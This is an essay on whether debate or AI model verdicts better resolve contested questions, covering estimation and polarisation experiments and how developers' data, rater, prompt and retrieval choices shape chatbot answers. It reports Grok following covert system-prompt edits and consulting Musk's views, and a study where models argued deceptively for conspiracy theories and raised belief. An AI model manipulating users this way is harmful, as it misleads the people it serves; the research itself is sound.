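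This makes Mill's advocates useful however one-sided they are, as long as someone else judges what they say. The experiments with printed arguments support the claim that people evaluate reasons well, at least on puzzles. They do not show that reasoning evolved for this purpose, but the case for public argument doesn't depend on that part of the theory.

People seem to underestimate how much discussion helps. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Most participants, including specialists, expected too little from discussion.

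### Why discussion improves some estimates and spoils others

Argument works unusually well on puzzles, because people can see that the answer is right once they hear the explanation. Nobody can demonstrate the height of the Eiffel Tower that way. For questions like that one, researchers long advised people to keep their estimates independent and average them, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

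In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested that advice on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers and gave the audience 20 seconds to write down each estimate. People then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

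Averaging the answers of four groups gave an error 49.2% smaller than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 individuals. Having a second try does not explain this, because on the questions that nobody had discussed, second estimates reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3%. The researchers also tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven mechanical rules, such as taking the middle estimate or following the most confident member, and the real groups were more accurate than every rule. When the experiment was repeated in a laboratory with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions. The average of four of these student groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first estimates from the original event.

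After discussion, the estimates of people in the same group moved closer together, as critics of discussion would predict, but the groups moved further apart. Averaging across groups therefore still cancelled many of their errors. Averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of estimates from people in the same group. So a crowd may gain more from many separate discussions than from one big one.

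Groups in the experiment discussed only four questions, and the laboratory version used the same four. The main comparison uses the 280 groups with complete answers, out of more than 900 that might have taken part. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study in which small groups of people judge debates between AI systems, reviews several other experiments with similar results, in which small groups were enough to make a crowd wiser. It also mentions research from 2023 on people who share a bias, in which small groups were more likely to track the truth than large ones, as Condorcet's figures for voters who are right 40% of the time would lead one to expect.

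Other experiments have found that discussion makes estimates worse. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, suggest that this happens because some people talk more, persuade better or refuse to change their estimates, which moves the average towards them. If one person's estimate is H and the others' average is L, the group's average after discussion is CH + (1 − C)L, where C is that person's influence. In a group of five equally influential people, C is one fifth. If C is larger, the average moves towards H, which helps only if H lies in the direction of the truth.

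Discussion can make a group's average estimate better or worse, as a made-up case shows. Five people estimate a quantity at 100, 200, 250, 300 and 900, so their average is 350. If the true figure is 250, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, and the average will probably improve if a random one of them does most of the talking. If the true figure is 500, only the person who said 900 is on the right side, and a randomly chosen talker will make the average worse four times out of five. Becker and colleagues therefore predict that discussion helps when more than half of the first estimates lie on the true side of the average, and harms when fewer than half do. The rule can fail if one person dominates so completely that the group overshoots the truth. They reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with preregistered hypotheses, and the results supported the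 prediction. The effect on accuracy was more stable when people exchanged only numbers.

This rule is hard to use, because one has to know the truth to know which side of the average it lies on. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found a sign that people can observe in advance, which is how the initial guesses are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. In most tasks the majority of guesses were fairly low and a few were enormous, which pulled up the simple average. An influential person is unlikely to be one of the few wild guessers, and will usually pull the average back down. Groups did better with concentrated influence in these cases, and with evenly spread influence when the guesses had no such long tail. The researchers conclude that no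 single pattern of influence is best for every question.

Unequal influence is therefore a weaker objection to debate than it may seem, because loud participants can correct a crowd as well as mislead it. But when loudness is unrelated to accuracy, such a correction is luck, whereas the people who changed their minds in the puzzle experiments had understood why.

### Arguing about politics

People from the same party can make each other more accurate, even on political questions where they may care more about their side than about the answer. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, a 2019 paper by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, tested this in two online experiments. According to the news site Inverse, 2,240 people took part. They gave numerical answers to politically charged factual questions, saw the average answer of peers from their own party, and could then revise. Revised estimates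 were more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together, even though neither party saw the other's answers.

This encouraging result about echo chambers may depend on the participants' unusual incentives. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports Becker's warning that they were motivated to be accurate, and that a group motivated to stir up controversy might behave differently. *Do you really believe that?* also suggests that incentives matter a good deal. About 15% of the Republicans in that study vehemently denied that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of the Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial composition and its crime rate. These extreme groups disappeared from the data when the researchers offered money for accurate estimates on the same subjects. People may therefore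 say some things in political arguments to express loyalty, and evidence is unlikely to change what they say if they do not quite believe it.

The partisan crowds also exchanged numbers rather than reasons, so Wikipedia is a better source of evidence about arguments between real opponents. Its volunteer editors have to agree on a single text for each article, and they argue about it on the article's "talk page". Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits and found that politically mixed teams produced better articles than teams whose members all leaned the same way. Mixed teams also did better than teams of moderates, so the advantage came from having strong partisans on both sides.

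An earlier version, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), explains that the researchers measured quality with a program that Wikipedia's parent organisation had developed to place articles on a six-step scale, from "Stub" to "Featured article". The program uses only the content of an article, not information about its editors. The researchers allowed for the length of each article, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Even so, a high rating does not prove that an article is accurate. Editors also choose what they work on, so perhaps partisans who can tolerate their opponents stay on an article while the others leave.

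Research on the separate Wikipedias in Serbian, Croatian and related languages also supports the finding. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) identifies political division among the Serbian edition's editors as one of its strengths. It gives the same explanation as Shi and colleagues, that opponents have longer and more argumentative discussions, which lead to articles that present several points of view instead of favouring one. Wikipedia's rules probably matter too, because editors have to produce a shared article, whereas people who argue on social media can stop at any time and leave two incompatible accounts.

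### Groups that become more extreme

Discussion among people who already agree can have a very different result. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 Colorado citizens into small groups, mostly of six. Some groups came from Boulder, a largely liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a largely conservative one. Each group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples.

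*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, and the gap between the two cities widened. Psychologists call this shift group polarisation. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that the participants' anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme and more alike, so the shift was more than public politeness.

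Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests a reason. Six people who favour a treaty may each know three different arguments for it and one against. If they mention only the favourable ones, each hears fifteen new reasons to support the treaty and none to oppose it. Nobody has a motive to examine the fifteen critically. People would shift this way even if they responded sensibly to every argument, because the selection of arguments is so one-sided.

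The Colorado experiment was small, and it measured opinions on questions with no known correct answer, so the more extreme opinions may have been more accurate. Discussion also pushed groups further apart in Buenos Aires, which Navajas and colleagues themselves compare with group polarisation, yet the estimates improved. The difference is that the researchers in Buenos Aires then averaged the groups' estimates, which allowed errors to cancel out. In Colorado, nobody combined the groups' opinions, and the liberals of Boulder and the conservatives of Colorado Springs went home without hearing each other's conclusions, so neither group could challenge the other's errors.

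Polarisation also depends on how organisers run a discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin has held many "deliberative polls", in which a sample of citizens receives briefing materials on an issue and then discusses it. Sunstein (2000) mainly warns about group polarisation, but grants that Fishkin's groups do not polarise systematically, and attributes this to materials that set out the competing claims. Someone has to decide which claims to include, so the participants are trusting the organisers to provide a balanced set of arguments.

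### Can people share too much?

People in the Colorado groups heard too little from outside. The philosopher Kevin Zollman identified the opposite danger, in which a community shares its findings so fully that it settles on a false conclusion too soon.

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes the simulation that Zollman's argument uses. Each member of a community repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but nobody knows that B is better. Members use whichever treatment they currently believe is better, see how it turns out, and share the result with the people they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs. Over time the community tends towards consensus on either A or B.

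Doctors learn nothing more about a treatment once they all stop using it. If B cures 60% of patients, a doctor who tries it on ten of them will still see four or fewer recoveries about one time in six. If every doctor hears about this bad run, they may all give up on B, and no further results will correct the impression. If only a few neighbours hear about it, doctors elsewhere will continue to use B until its advantage becomes clear. Zollman found that less connected communities were more likely to reach the right conclusion, although they took longer. They preserved what he called transient diversity, in which people disagree for long enough to investigate the alternatives but not for ever. Giving members strong initial opinions had a similar benefit. This fits Rauch's remark that dogmatic scientists do little harm, and suggests that they may even do some good by sticking with an idea after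 early bad luck.

However, when Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), the benefit often vanished. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) quotes a summary of their conclusion that the effect arises only on problems where the better option is hard to recognise. If B is clearly better than A, or if each person collects plenty of data, a misleading run is unlikely to convince anyone for long. Rosenstock and colleagues warn against using the original result as practical advice, and call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

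Later models have found that more connection can help or harm a group. In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), people who can see more of each other's results experiment less, because they can wait for somebody else to take the risk. They ignore how their own experiments would benefit others. In small communities, one extra connection can therefore leave people worse off on average if it leads someone to stop experimenting. In very large communities, more connection never lowers the average benefit, but it may stop raising it beyond a certain point. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025), a simulation of groups searching for food, found that search was most efficient at an intermediate level of connection, again because diversity lasted for a while and then faded. According to *Collaborative Spatial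 Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showed that the effect of an efficient network also depends on how its members learn from one another.

The members of these simulated communities pass on results but don't argue much, which *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes as "at least a very limited notion of 'argument'". A real doctor could object that ten patients are too few, or that the ones who failed to recover were already very ill. Such objections would protect a well-connected community from being misled by unlucky results, without anyone having to withhold them. So Zollman's work is better evidence for continuing to test an unpopular option than for keeping people apart.

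### The conditions that debate needs

The second premise of the case for debate was that different people make different mistakes. The experiments suggest that this is most likely when people form a view before hearing from others and draw on different sources. In both the puzzle studies and the Buenos Aires experiment, everyone wrote down an answer before talking. On social media, people often see a claim together with other people's reactions to it, so they can encounter a popular mistake before they have thought for themselves. People don't need to be completely independent, since one dissenter with a good explanation was enough in the Swiss groups.

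The premise that somebody has the knowledge and the motive to find a fault holds less often. The whole group may lack the knowledge. In a 1993 experiment that Trouche and colleagues discuss, Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave schoolchildren a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which the children had presumably never learned to do. Group discussion made their answers worse. The children may have had better arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one, as is often the case with wrong theories in physics. Even a person who does know may keep quiet. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found in 2013 that people who were alone in having the right answer tended not to express it if they were not very confident. Trouche and colleagues saw something similar among 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten. On two arithmetic problems, groups with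 at least one correct member almost always ended up with the right answer. On a problem about a stamp collector's transactions, they did so in only 8 cases out of 13, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

The premise that true claims do better under criticism depends on listeners who can follow the argument and want to be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when a group has common incentives but disagrees about something. A team solving a puzzle has both. The Colorado groups had little disagreement, and political opponents often have no common incentive. X users were not paid to date the Boston footage correctly. Politics can also distort people's choice of whom to listen to. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that participants believed people who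 shared their political views were better at tasks unrelated to politics. Participants turned to these people for help even when others had been more accurate, and were more influenced by them.

Whether listeners can follow an argument depends partly on the subject, and policy disputes rarely offer evidence as easy to check as the Boston footage. Researchers can rarely test whether argument improves accuracy in such disputes, because they can measure accuracy only when they already know the answer. Most of the direct evidence that argument brings people closer to the truth therefore comes from questions that could be settled quickly, rather than from those people have argued about for decades.

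## What has been decided before a model gives its verdict

People have argued for decades about rent control, which limits what landlords may charge. Anyone tired of the argument can ask a chatbot "Does rent control make housing dearer overall?" and get an answer in seconds. Critics of delegation object that the answer depends on judgements that other people have already made. Their argument has four premises:

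1. Evidence alone cannot settle a contested question. Somebody also has to choose which evidence counts, how much weight it gets and what the question means.
2. When a model gives the verdict, a fairly small number of people have made many of these choices in advance.
3. The person who asks cannot see most of them.
4. Anyone who accepts the verdict relies on the choices behind it.

The critics conclude that delegation leaves the dispute unresolved and moves it out of the disputants' reach.

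A developer's choices matter here only if other reasonable choices would have led to a different verdict. Any sensible way of weighing the evidence dates the Boston footage to October 2025, so people can accept that date without taking a side on how to weigh evidence. The critics therefore need to show that a developer's choices change a model's answers, and that reasonable people could have chosen differently.

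### What the question leaves open

Economists have good evidence that rent control holds down rents in the homes it covers. Its effect on everyone else is harder to establish. San Francisco voters extended rent control to more buildings in 1994. In 2019, Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian estimated that the extension made covered tenants more likely to stay at their addresses, but also led affected landlords to cut their supply of rental housing by 15%, which raised rents across the city by about 5%.

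Even exact figures might not settle the question. Imagine a city where all flats would cost the same without rent control. The law covers 40% of them and makes those 10% cheaper, while the other 60% become 5% dearer. The average rent falls by 1% (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1). If the uncontrolled flats become 8% dearer instead, the average rises by 0.8%. Researchers can try to find out which figure is right. But even in the first case, people who move to the city next year and can find only uncontrolled flats will pay 5% more. Measurement can't determine whether "overall" refers to the average tenant or gives extra weight to newcomers, because that depends on whose costs matter.

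A model's answer depends on choices at six stages. Most of these choices involve both a factual question, which evidence could in principle settle, and a question of values.

| Stage | Factual question | Evaluative question |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | How accurate are the available studies, news reports and tenants' stories? | Whose experience of rent control deserves a place? |
| Weighting sources | Which kinds of source are usually right about housing? | How much should first-hand testimony count beside a journal article? |
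| Post-training | Which of two answers fits the research better? | Should the model give a verdict or set out both sides? |
| System prompt | Do newspapers report on housing accurately? | How blunt should the model be on a divisive subject? |
| Retrieving pages | Which pages are relevant and up to date? | Should each side get equal space? |
| Writing one answer | How large are the effects, and would they be similar in another city? | Do future tenants matter as much as present ones? |

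### Text, weights and ratings

Developers collect most of their training text from the web. They may have no right to copy an economics journal, and they can't collect the experiences of tenants who never wrote them down. They then weight each source, which determines how strongly its statements count in what the model learns. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of a far larger collection of web pages. OpenAI had also filtered those pages with a program that favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

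Such a filter is meant to remove junk, and its designers probably weren't thinking about housing policy. But it may still favour the way economists write over the way tenants do. Developers of leading models now rarely publish these details, so a user can't tell whether landlords' associations or tenants' unions supplied more of what a model learned about rents.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reviews two earlier findings that help show where a model's leanings come from. Shangbin Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that training models on politically one-sided text meaningfully shifted their answers. David Rozado found in 2024 that models were relatively unbiased after their initial training but leaned left after further training.

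That later stage, post-training, relies on human raters as well as written principles. Suppose five people compare two replies about rent control. One reply says rent control makes housing more expensive overall, and the other says the effect depends on how the law is written. Three people prefer the first. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the training data look the same as if all five had agreed.

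Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call this loss of relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization". They cite abuse-detection systems that mislabelled posts in African American English as toxic. Developers often treat disagreement among raters as noise when a question has a right answer, but Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that it is useful even then, because the minority may know something the others don't. Disagreement also shows how much confidence a label deserves.

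Developers also use models in place of human raters, which can introduce judgements that the finished chatbot doesn't show. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, policy controversies and unsolved scientific problems. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could choose a neutral option, but they took sides much more often when they judged other answers or took part in a debate. A model that gives users a balanced reply about rent control might therefore favour one side when it rates answers for another model's training.

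Written principles are easier to examine. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the models to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for fair descriptions of significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support.

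These are sensible rules, but somebody still has to decide which questions count as contested and which sources count as reliable. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked prominent American economists whether limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing in cities such as New York. Only 2% agreed, and 81% disagreed. A model may reasonably give a fairly plain answer if "contested" means that experts disagree, but under the same rule it should give a balanced one if the word means that voters disagree.

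### Instructions and retrieved pages

A developer can also change a model's answers without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began to publish Grok's prompts.

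In early July, xAI deliberately added an instruction for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another instruction was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness. The company later attributed the posts to a software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Outsiders could not establish how much each change had contributed. None of these instructions mentioned rents, but an instruction to distrust the media could easily affect how much weight a model gives a newspaper's report on rent control.

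The pages that a model retrieves can matter even more. Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 contested issues from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, and arguments people had written for each side. They asked nine models to choose a side, first without any arguments and then after reading various selections. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. After the researchers added one argument in favour, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points.

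These tests probably exaggerate the effect on ordinary answers because they made the models choose between two positions. Responding to evidence is also desirable, since Grok got the Boston date right only after it drew on other people's findings. But a model that responds to evidence depends heavily on whatever selects that evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov cite research showing that adding statistics and quotations to a web page raises its rank in AI-powered search, which an organised lobby can do more easily than a tenant. The model's own search may also be one-sided. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had been trying to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions.

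Finally, the model has to settle on one answer. When Radharapu and colleagues didn't offer GPT-4o an explicit neutral option, it often chose one of the two sides, so a user who demands a yes or no may influence the verdict more than they realise. Chance can also play a part. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests on whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers split evenly when it had no arguments to read. Somebody who asked it once would have received one side's answer, with no sign that the next user might get the opposite.

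### One model, opposite conclusions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of instructions in controlled experiments, which the changes to Grok were not. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in most of the studies they allowed it to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

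The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants in both studies rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. This supports the premise that the choices are hard to see, because people could not tell from the conversation that the researchers had chosen the model's conclusion in advance.

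In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate, truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in the theory by about 11 points, but raised it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the model did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Even accurate statements could mislead people when the model selected suggestive facts or left out context. A reader who checks every sentence of an answer about rent control may likewise miss that it describes only the studies on one side.

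The fourth study compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. So OpenAI's earlier choices about GPT-5.2 largely overrode the researchers' instruction. That was a good outcome here, but it shows that a published system prompt does not reveal everything that governs an answer.

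These experiments show how far instructions can move a model, but not how far developers actually move the chatbots they sell. In the first two studies, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered average belief to between 3 and 6 points below its starting level. But everyone who had heard the case for a theory received this correction immediately, so the studies cannot show how long the false belief would have lasted without it.

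### Which way models lean

Measurements of ordinary models better show what users encounter. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that studies have consistently found most leading models to be left of centre. Some studies also place Grok left of centre, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. DeepSeek's models resemble most others on economic and social questions but differ on geopolitics. France's Mistral tends towards the centre, with uneven biases for and against particular political groups.

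Measurements of a model's political lean depend on how researchers ask the questions. Many researchers have used multiple-choice political quizzes, but Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' answers can change when the models can reply freely or when the wording changes slightly. The political centre also differs between countries. A lean does not prove that a model is wrong, because an accurate answer will favour one side if the evidence does.

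Triedman and Shmatikov avoid some of these problems by comparing models with one another rather than with a political centre. They asked five models the same neutrally worded questions on all 107 issues, with no arguments to read. On 21 issues, every model almost always chose the same side. On 12 others, at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points. For example, Claude Opus 4 was strongly against school uniforms, unlike the other four. On an issue like that, the user's choice of chatbot can almost decide the verdict.

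Measuring slant requires judgement. Vlahos and colleagues gave four models the same detailed definition of neutrality and asked them to rate encyclopedia articles about politicians. Claude Opus 4.6 classed 25% of the articles as neutral, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro classed 86.9%. The models seldom disagreed about the direction of a bias, but they differed greatly about how much bias an article could contain and still count as neutral.

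### An encyclopedia with one reviewer

The articles in that study came from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, so they allow a comparison between text that people argue over and text that a model settles. Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 after complaining that Wikipedia was biased towards the left. The two encyclopedias are not fully independent. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles and found that 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia.

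Where Grok departed from Wikipedia, it used more sources but often worse ones. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Using Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company. But ratings by outside experts also showed that Grokipedia relied less on high-quality sources.

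How Wikipedia and Grokipedia handle disagreement matters more for the critics' argument. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Wikipedia contributors can change an article directly, others can undo the change, and readers can see the whole history. On Grokipedia, people can only propose changes, and a model decides whether to accept them. The model explains its decisions, but contributors can't appeal to a second reviewer. Hadad and colleagues also found that Grok was more likely to rewrite an article if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing one another's work on it. Rewriting those articles replaced a visible argument with a single text.

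Its rewriting was less drastic than this might suggest. Hadad and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories mostly described the same relationships between the same people and organisations, and differed mainly in tone.

Vlahos and colleagues measured the tone of 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about members of governments around the world. The four models they used as judges marked the article as biased in 39% of ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% for Wikipedia. Even Grok rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia's to those from parties that supported gay rights. A party's ideology explained about 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's. The researchers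 did not check the ratings against human judgements, but when they repeated a sample without the definition of neutrality, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

A well-informed reader can find many errors in either kind of text. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), a journalism professor, describes checking articles about himself. The Grokipedia article was labelled as fact-checked by Grok, but Adair counted 32 errors. A second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's much shorter article had no errors, but it emphasised trivial events and left out criticism of his work. Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding obscure details and can add balance.

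Grokipedia's single reviewer stopped working in spring 2026. *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?* (Gil, 2026) reports that researchers writing for Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, found no sign that any article had changed after 24 April. The researchers suggested a simple update to say that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested it, but the article still described the sale as a future event. *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* (PCWPlus) reports that the researchers checked 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found none that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected after 24 April.

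Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. Until then, many people who had found the fault and knew the right answer could not replace the false statement. On Wikipedia, any of them could have corrected the article, and one editor's absence would not have stopped the others. The researchers could at least discover the problem because Grokipedia, unlike most chatbots, has a public queue of suggestions.

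### How anyone could know that the judge is reliable

A developer might answer these criticisms by showing that its model is reliable, but *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* identifies why this is circular. A company can confirm that a filter for false claims is reliable only if it has some other way of knowing which claims are false.

Developers can avoid this circularity for some claims by using a held-out test. They set aside claims that they did not use in training and whose truth they have established by other means, then compare the model's verdicts with the known answers. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* objects that developers can test only a tiny fraction of a system's decisions, and that the system may perform worse on the rest.

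Checking a small fraction of a filter's verdicts can be enough to estimate its error rate. If it gets 5% of a random sample of 400 claims wrong, its error rate on all the claims is probably between 3% and 7%, whether there were ten thousand or ten million. But the sample has to be random, and somebody has to know the right answers. Developers can find answers for the date of a video or the capital of a country, so their tests tend to consist of questions like these. A model that does well on them may still be unreliable on rent control. Anyone who writes an official answer to the rent control question for a test has to decide what "overall" means and which studies to trust, so the test will measure whether the model agrees with those decisions.

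Developers could use expert consensus as the official answer instead. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that an apparent consensus may leave out dissenters, or include experts who went along with it for practical reasons. The most secure agreements are about facts such as the Sun being a star, which are of little help in political disputes. These are reasons for caution, but if the paper requires certainty, its standard is too high. Agreement among economists who have studied different cities with different methods is evidence about rent control, even if some of what they agree on later turns out to be wrong.

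Researchers can test models on contested questions in other ways. They could have a model forecast the effect of a new rent law and compare the forecast with what happens. They could also swap the political parties' names in a question to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Such tests can expose factual errors and inconsistent treatment, but they cannot show whether future tenants should count as much as present ones.

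The paper illustrates this limit with the phrase "killer vaccine". European regulators received about one report of a death for every 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, and the vaccine need not have caused the deaths reported. The paper argues that even if it did cause some of them, the phrase would mislead because it applies a safety standard that people seldom use elsewhere. A filter that flags the phrase therefore applies a judgement about acceptable risk as well as a factual one.

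The paper acknowledges that public argument cannot escape the circle either. People who have debated a question have no easy way of knowing whether they have reached the truth, and a persuasive minority may have convinced everyone else of something false. Untrustworthy sources can also copy whatever trustworthy ones do to win people's confidence. The paper's case for public argument is that it leaves every source open to challenge, including the ones that currently seem right. The circle is therefore a reason not to give either models or debate the final say merely because of a good reputation, but it does not show that models are less reliable than debate.

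### Judges and editors make choices too

Defenders of models can further argue that if embedded judgement is an objection to a model's verdict, it seems to be an objection to every verdict. Courts exclude some kinds of evidence before a trial begins, newspaper editors decide which experts to quote, and scientific panels decide which studies to include. Few of the people who accept their conclusions could list these choices.

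Vlahos and colleagues cite research suggesting that Wikipedia treats right-of-centre public figures somewhat more negatively, and that its editors are disproportionately young, white, male and Western. In 2026 Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger after he tried to recruit followers to help change its rules on representing different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, defends the ban in Techdirt's *wikipedia* pages, arguing that Sanger's methods broke rules meant to keep discussions fair, but concedes that less prominent articles don't consistently get enough attention. Adair could not improve the article about himself because Wikipedia prohibits people from editing their own biographies.

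This reply defeats the simplest form of the argument, since every judge has to make choices. In some ways a model's choices are even easier to investigate than a person's. Costello and colleagues could change one instruction and measure the result, and Triedman and Shmatikov gave each of five models more than 100,000 prompts. Nobody could question a judge or an editor that many times, or make them forget the previous question.

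People can do more about the choices that courts and editors make than about those built into a model. Both sides in a court case can object to evidence before the judgment. The judge usually has to give reasons, and the losing side can often appeal to different judges. A newspaper's critics can publish in another newspaper. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot can argue with it and may get a different answer, but this usually changes nothing for the next person who asks. Only the developer can alter the training or the standing instructions, and it can do so for all its users at once without telling them. The choices built into a model are also more remote from the dispute. A judge hears the case, whereas the people who filtered a model's training text may never have considered rent control.

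Some human institutions share these faults. Juries rarely explain their verdicts, and an expert panel may meet in private. A developer could also reduce these faults in a model by publishing its instructions, recording disagreement among its raters and giving outsiders a way to appeal. xAI took a step in this direction when it published Grok's prompts after public criticism of the answers about South Africa. It also removed the February instruction after users discovered it. Disputants therefore have more influence over a developer's choices than the critics' conclusion implies, but these choices changed only after somebody noticed something wrong with the answers, and only because the company agreed.

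## How accurate model verdicts are, and the case for relying on them

The case for delegation is that a model may still be right more often than the people who consult it, even though it depends on its developer's choices. Few disputes attract as many journalists and knowledgeable volunteers as the one over the Boston footage did. Someone who doubts a post may scroll past it, run a quick search or side with whoever shares their politics. If a chatbot does better than that, they have a good reason to accept its answer, even if a long argument among well-informed people would do better still.

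### Why chatbots might give experts more influence

The British philosopher Dan Williams made a widely discussed version of this case in an essay of 3 March 2026, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams thinks social media weakened experts by letting anyone reach a large audience. According to Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he believes this helped populists mainly because voters could find popular opinions that elites had marginalised and organise around them. Williams calls chatbots "a kind of anti-social media", according to the news site Hvylya. They have the opposite effect because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion.

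Part of the argument is that AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models accurate. Williams says that a company promising expert-level answers has little to gain from a model that gives partisan or false ones, and risks lawsuits and a bad reputation. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that law firms will not pay for a model that misreports case law. It is also hard to build a model that reasons carefully only for lawyers. Social media companies lack these incentives because they earn money from whatever holds people's attention.

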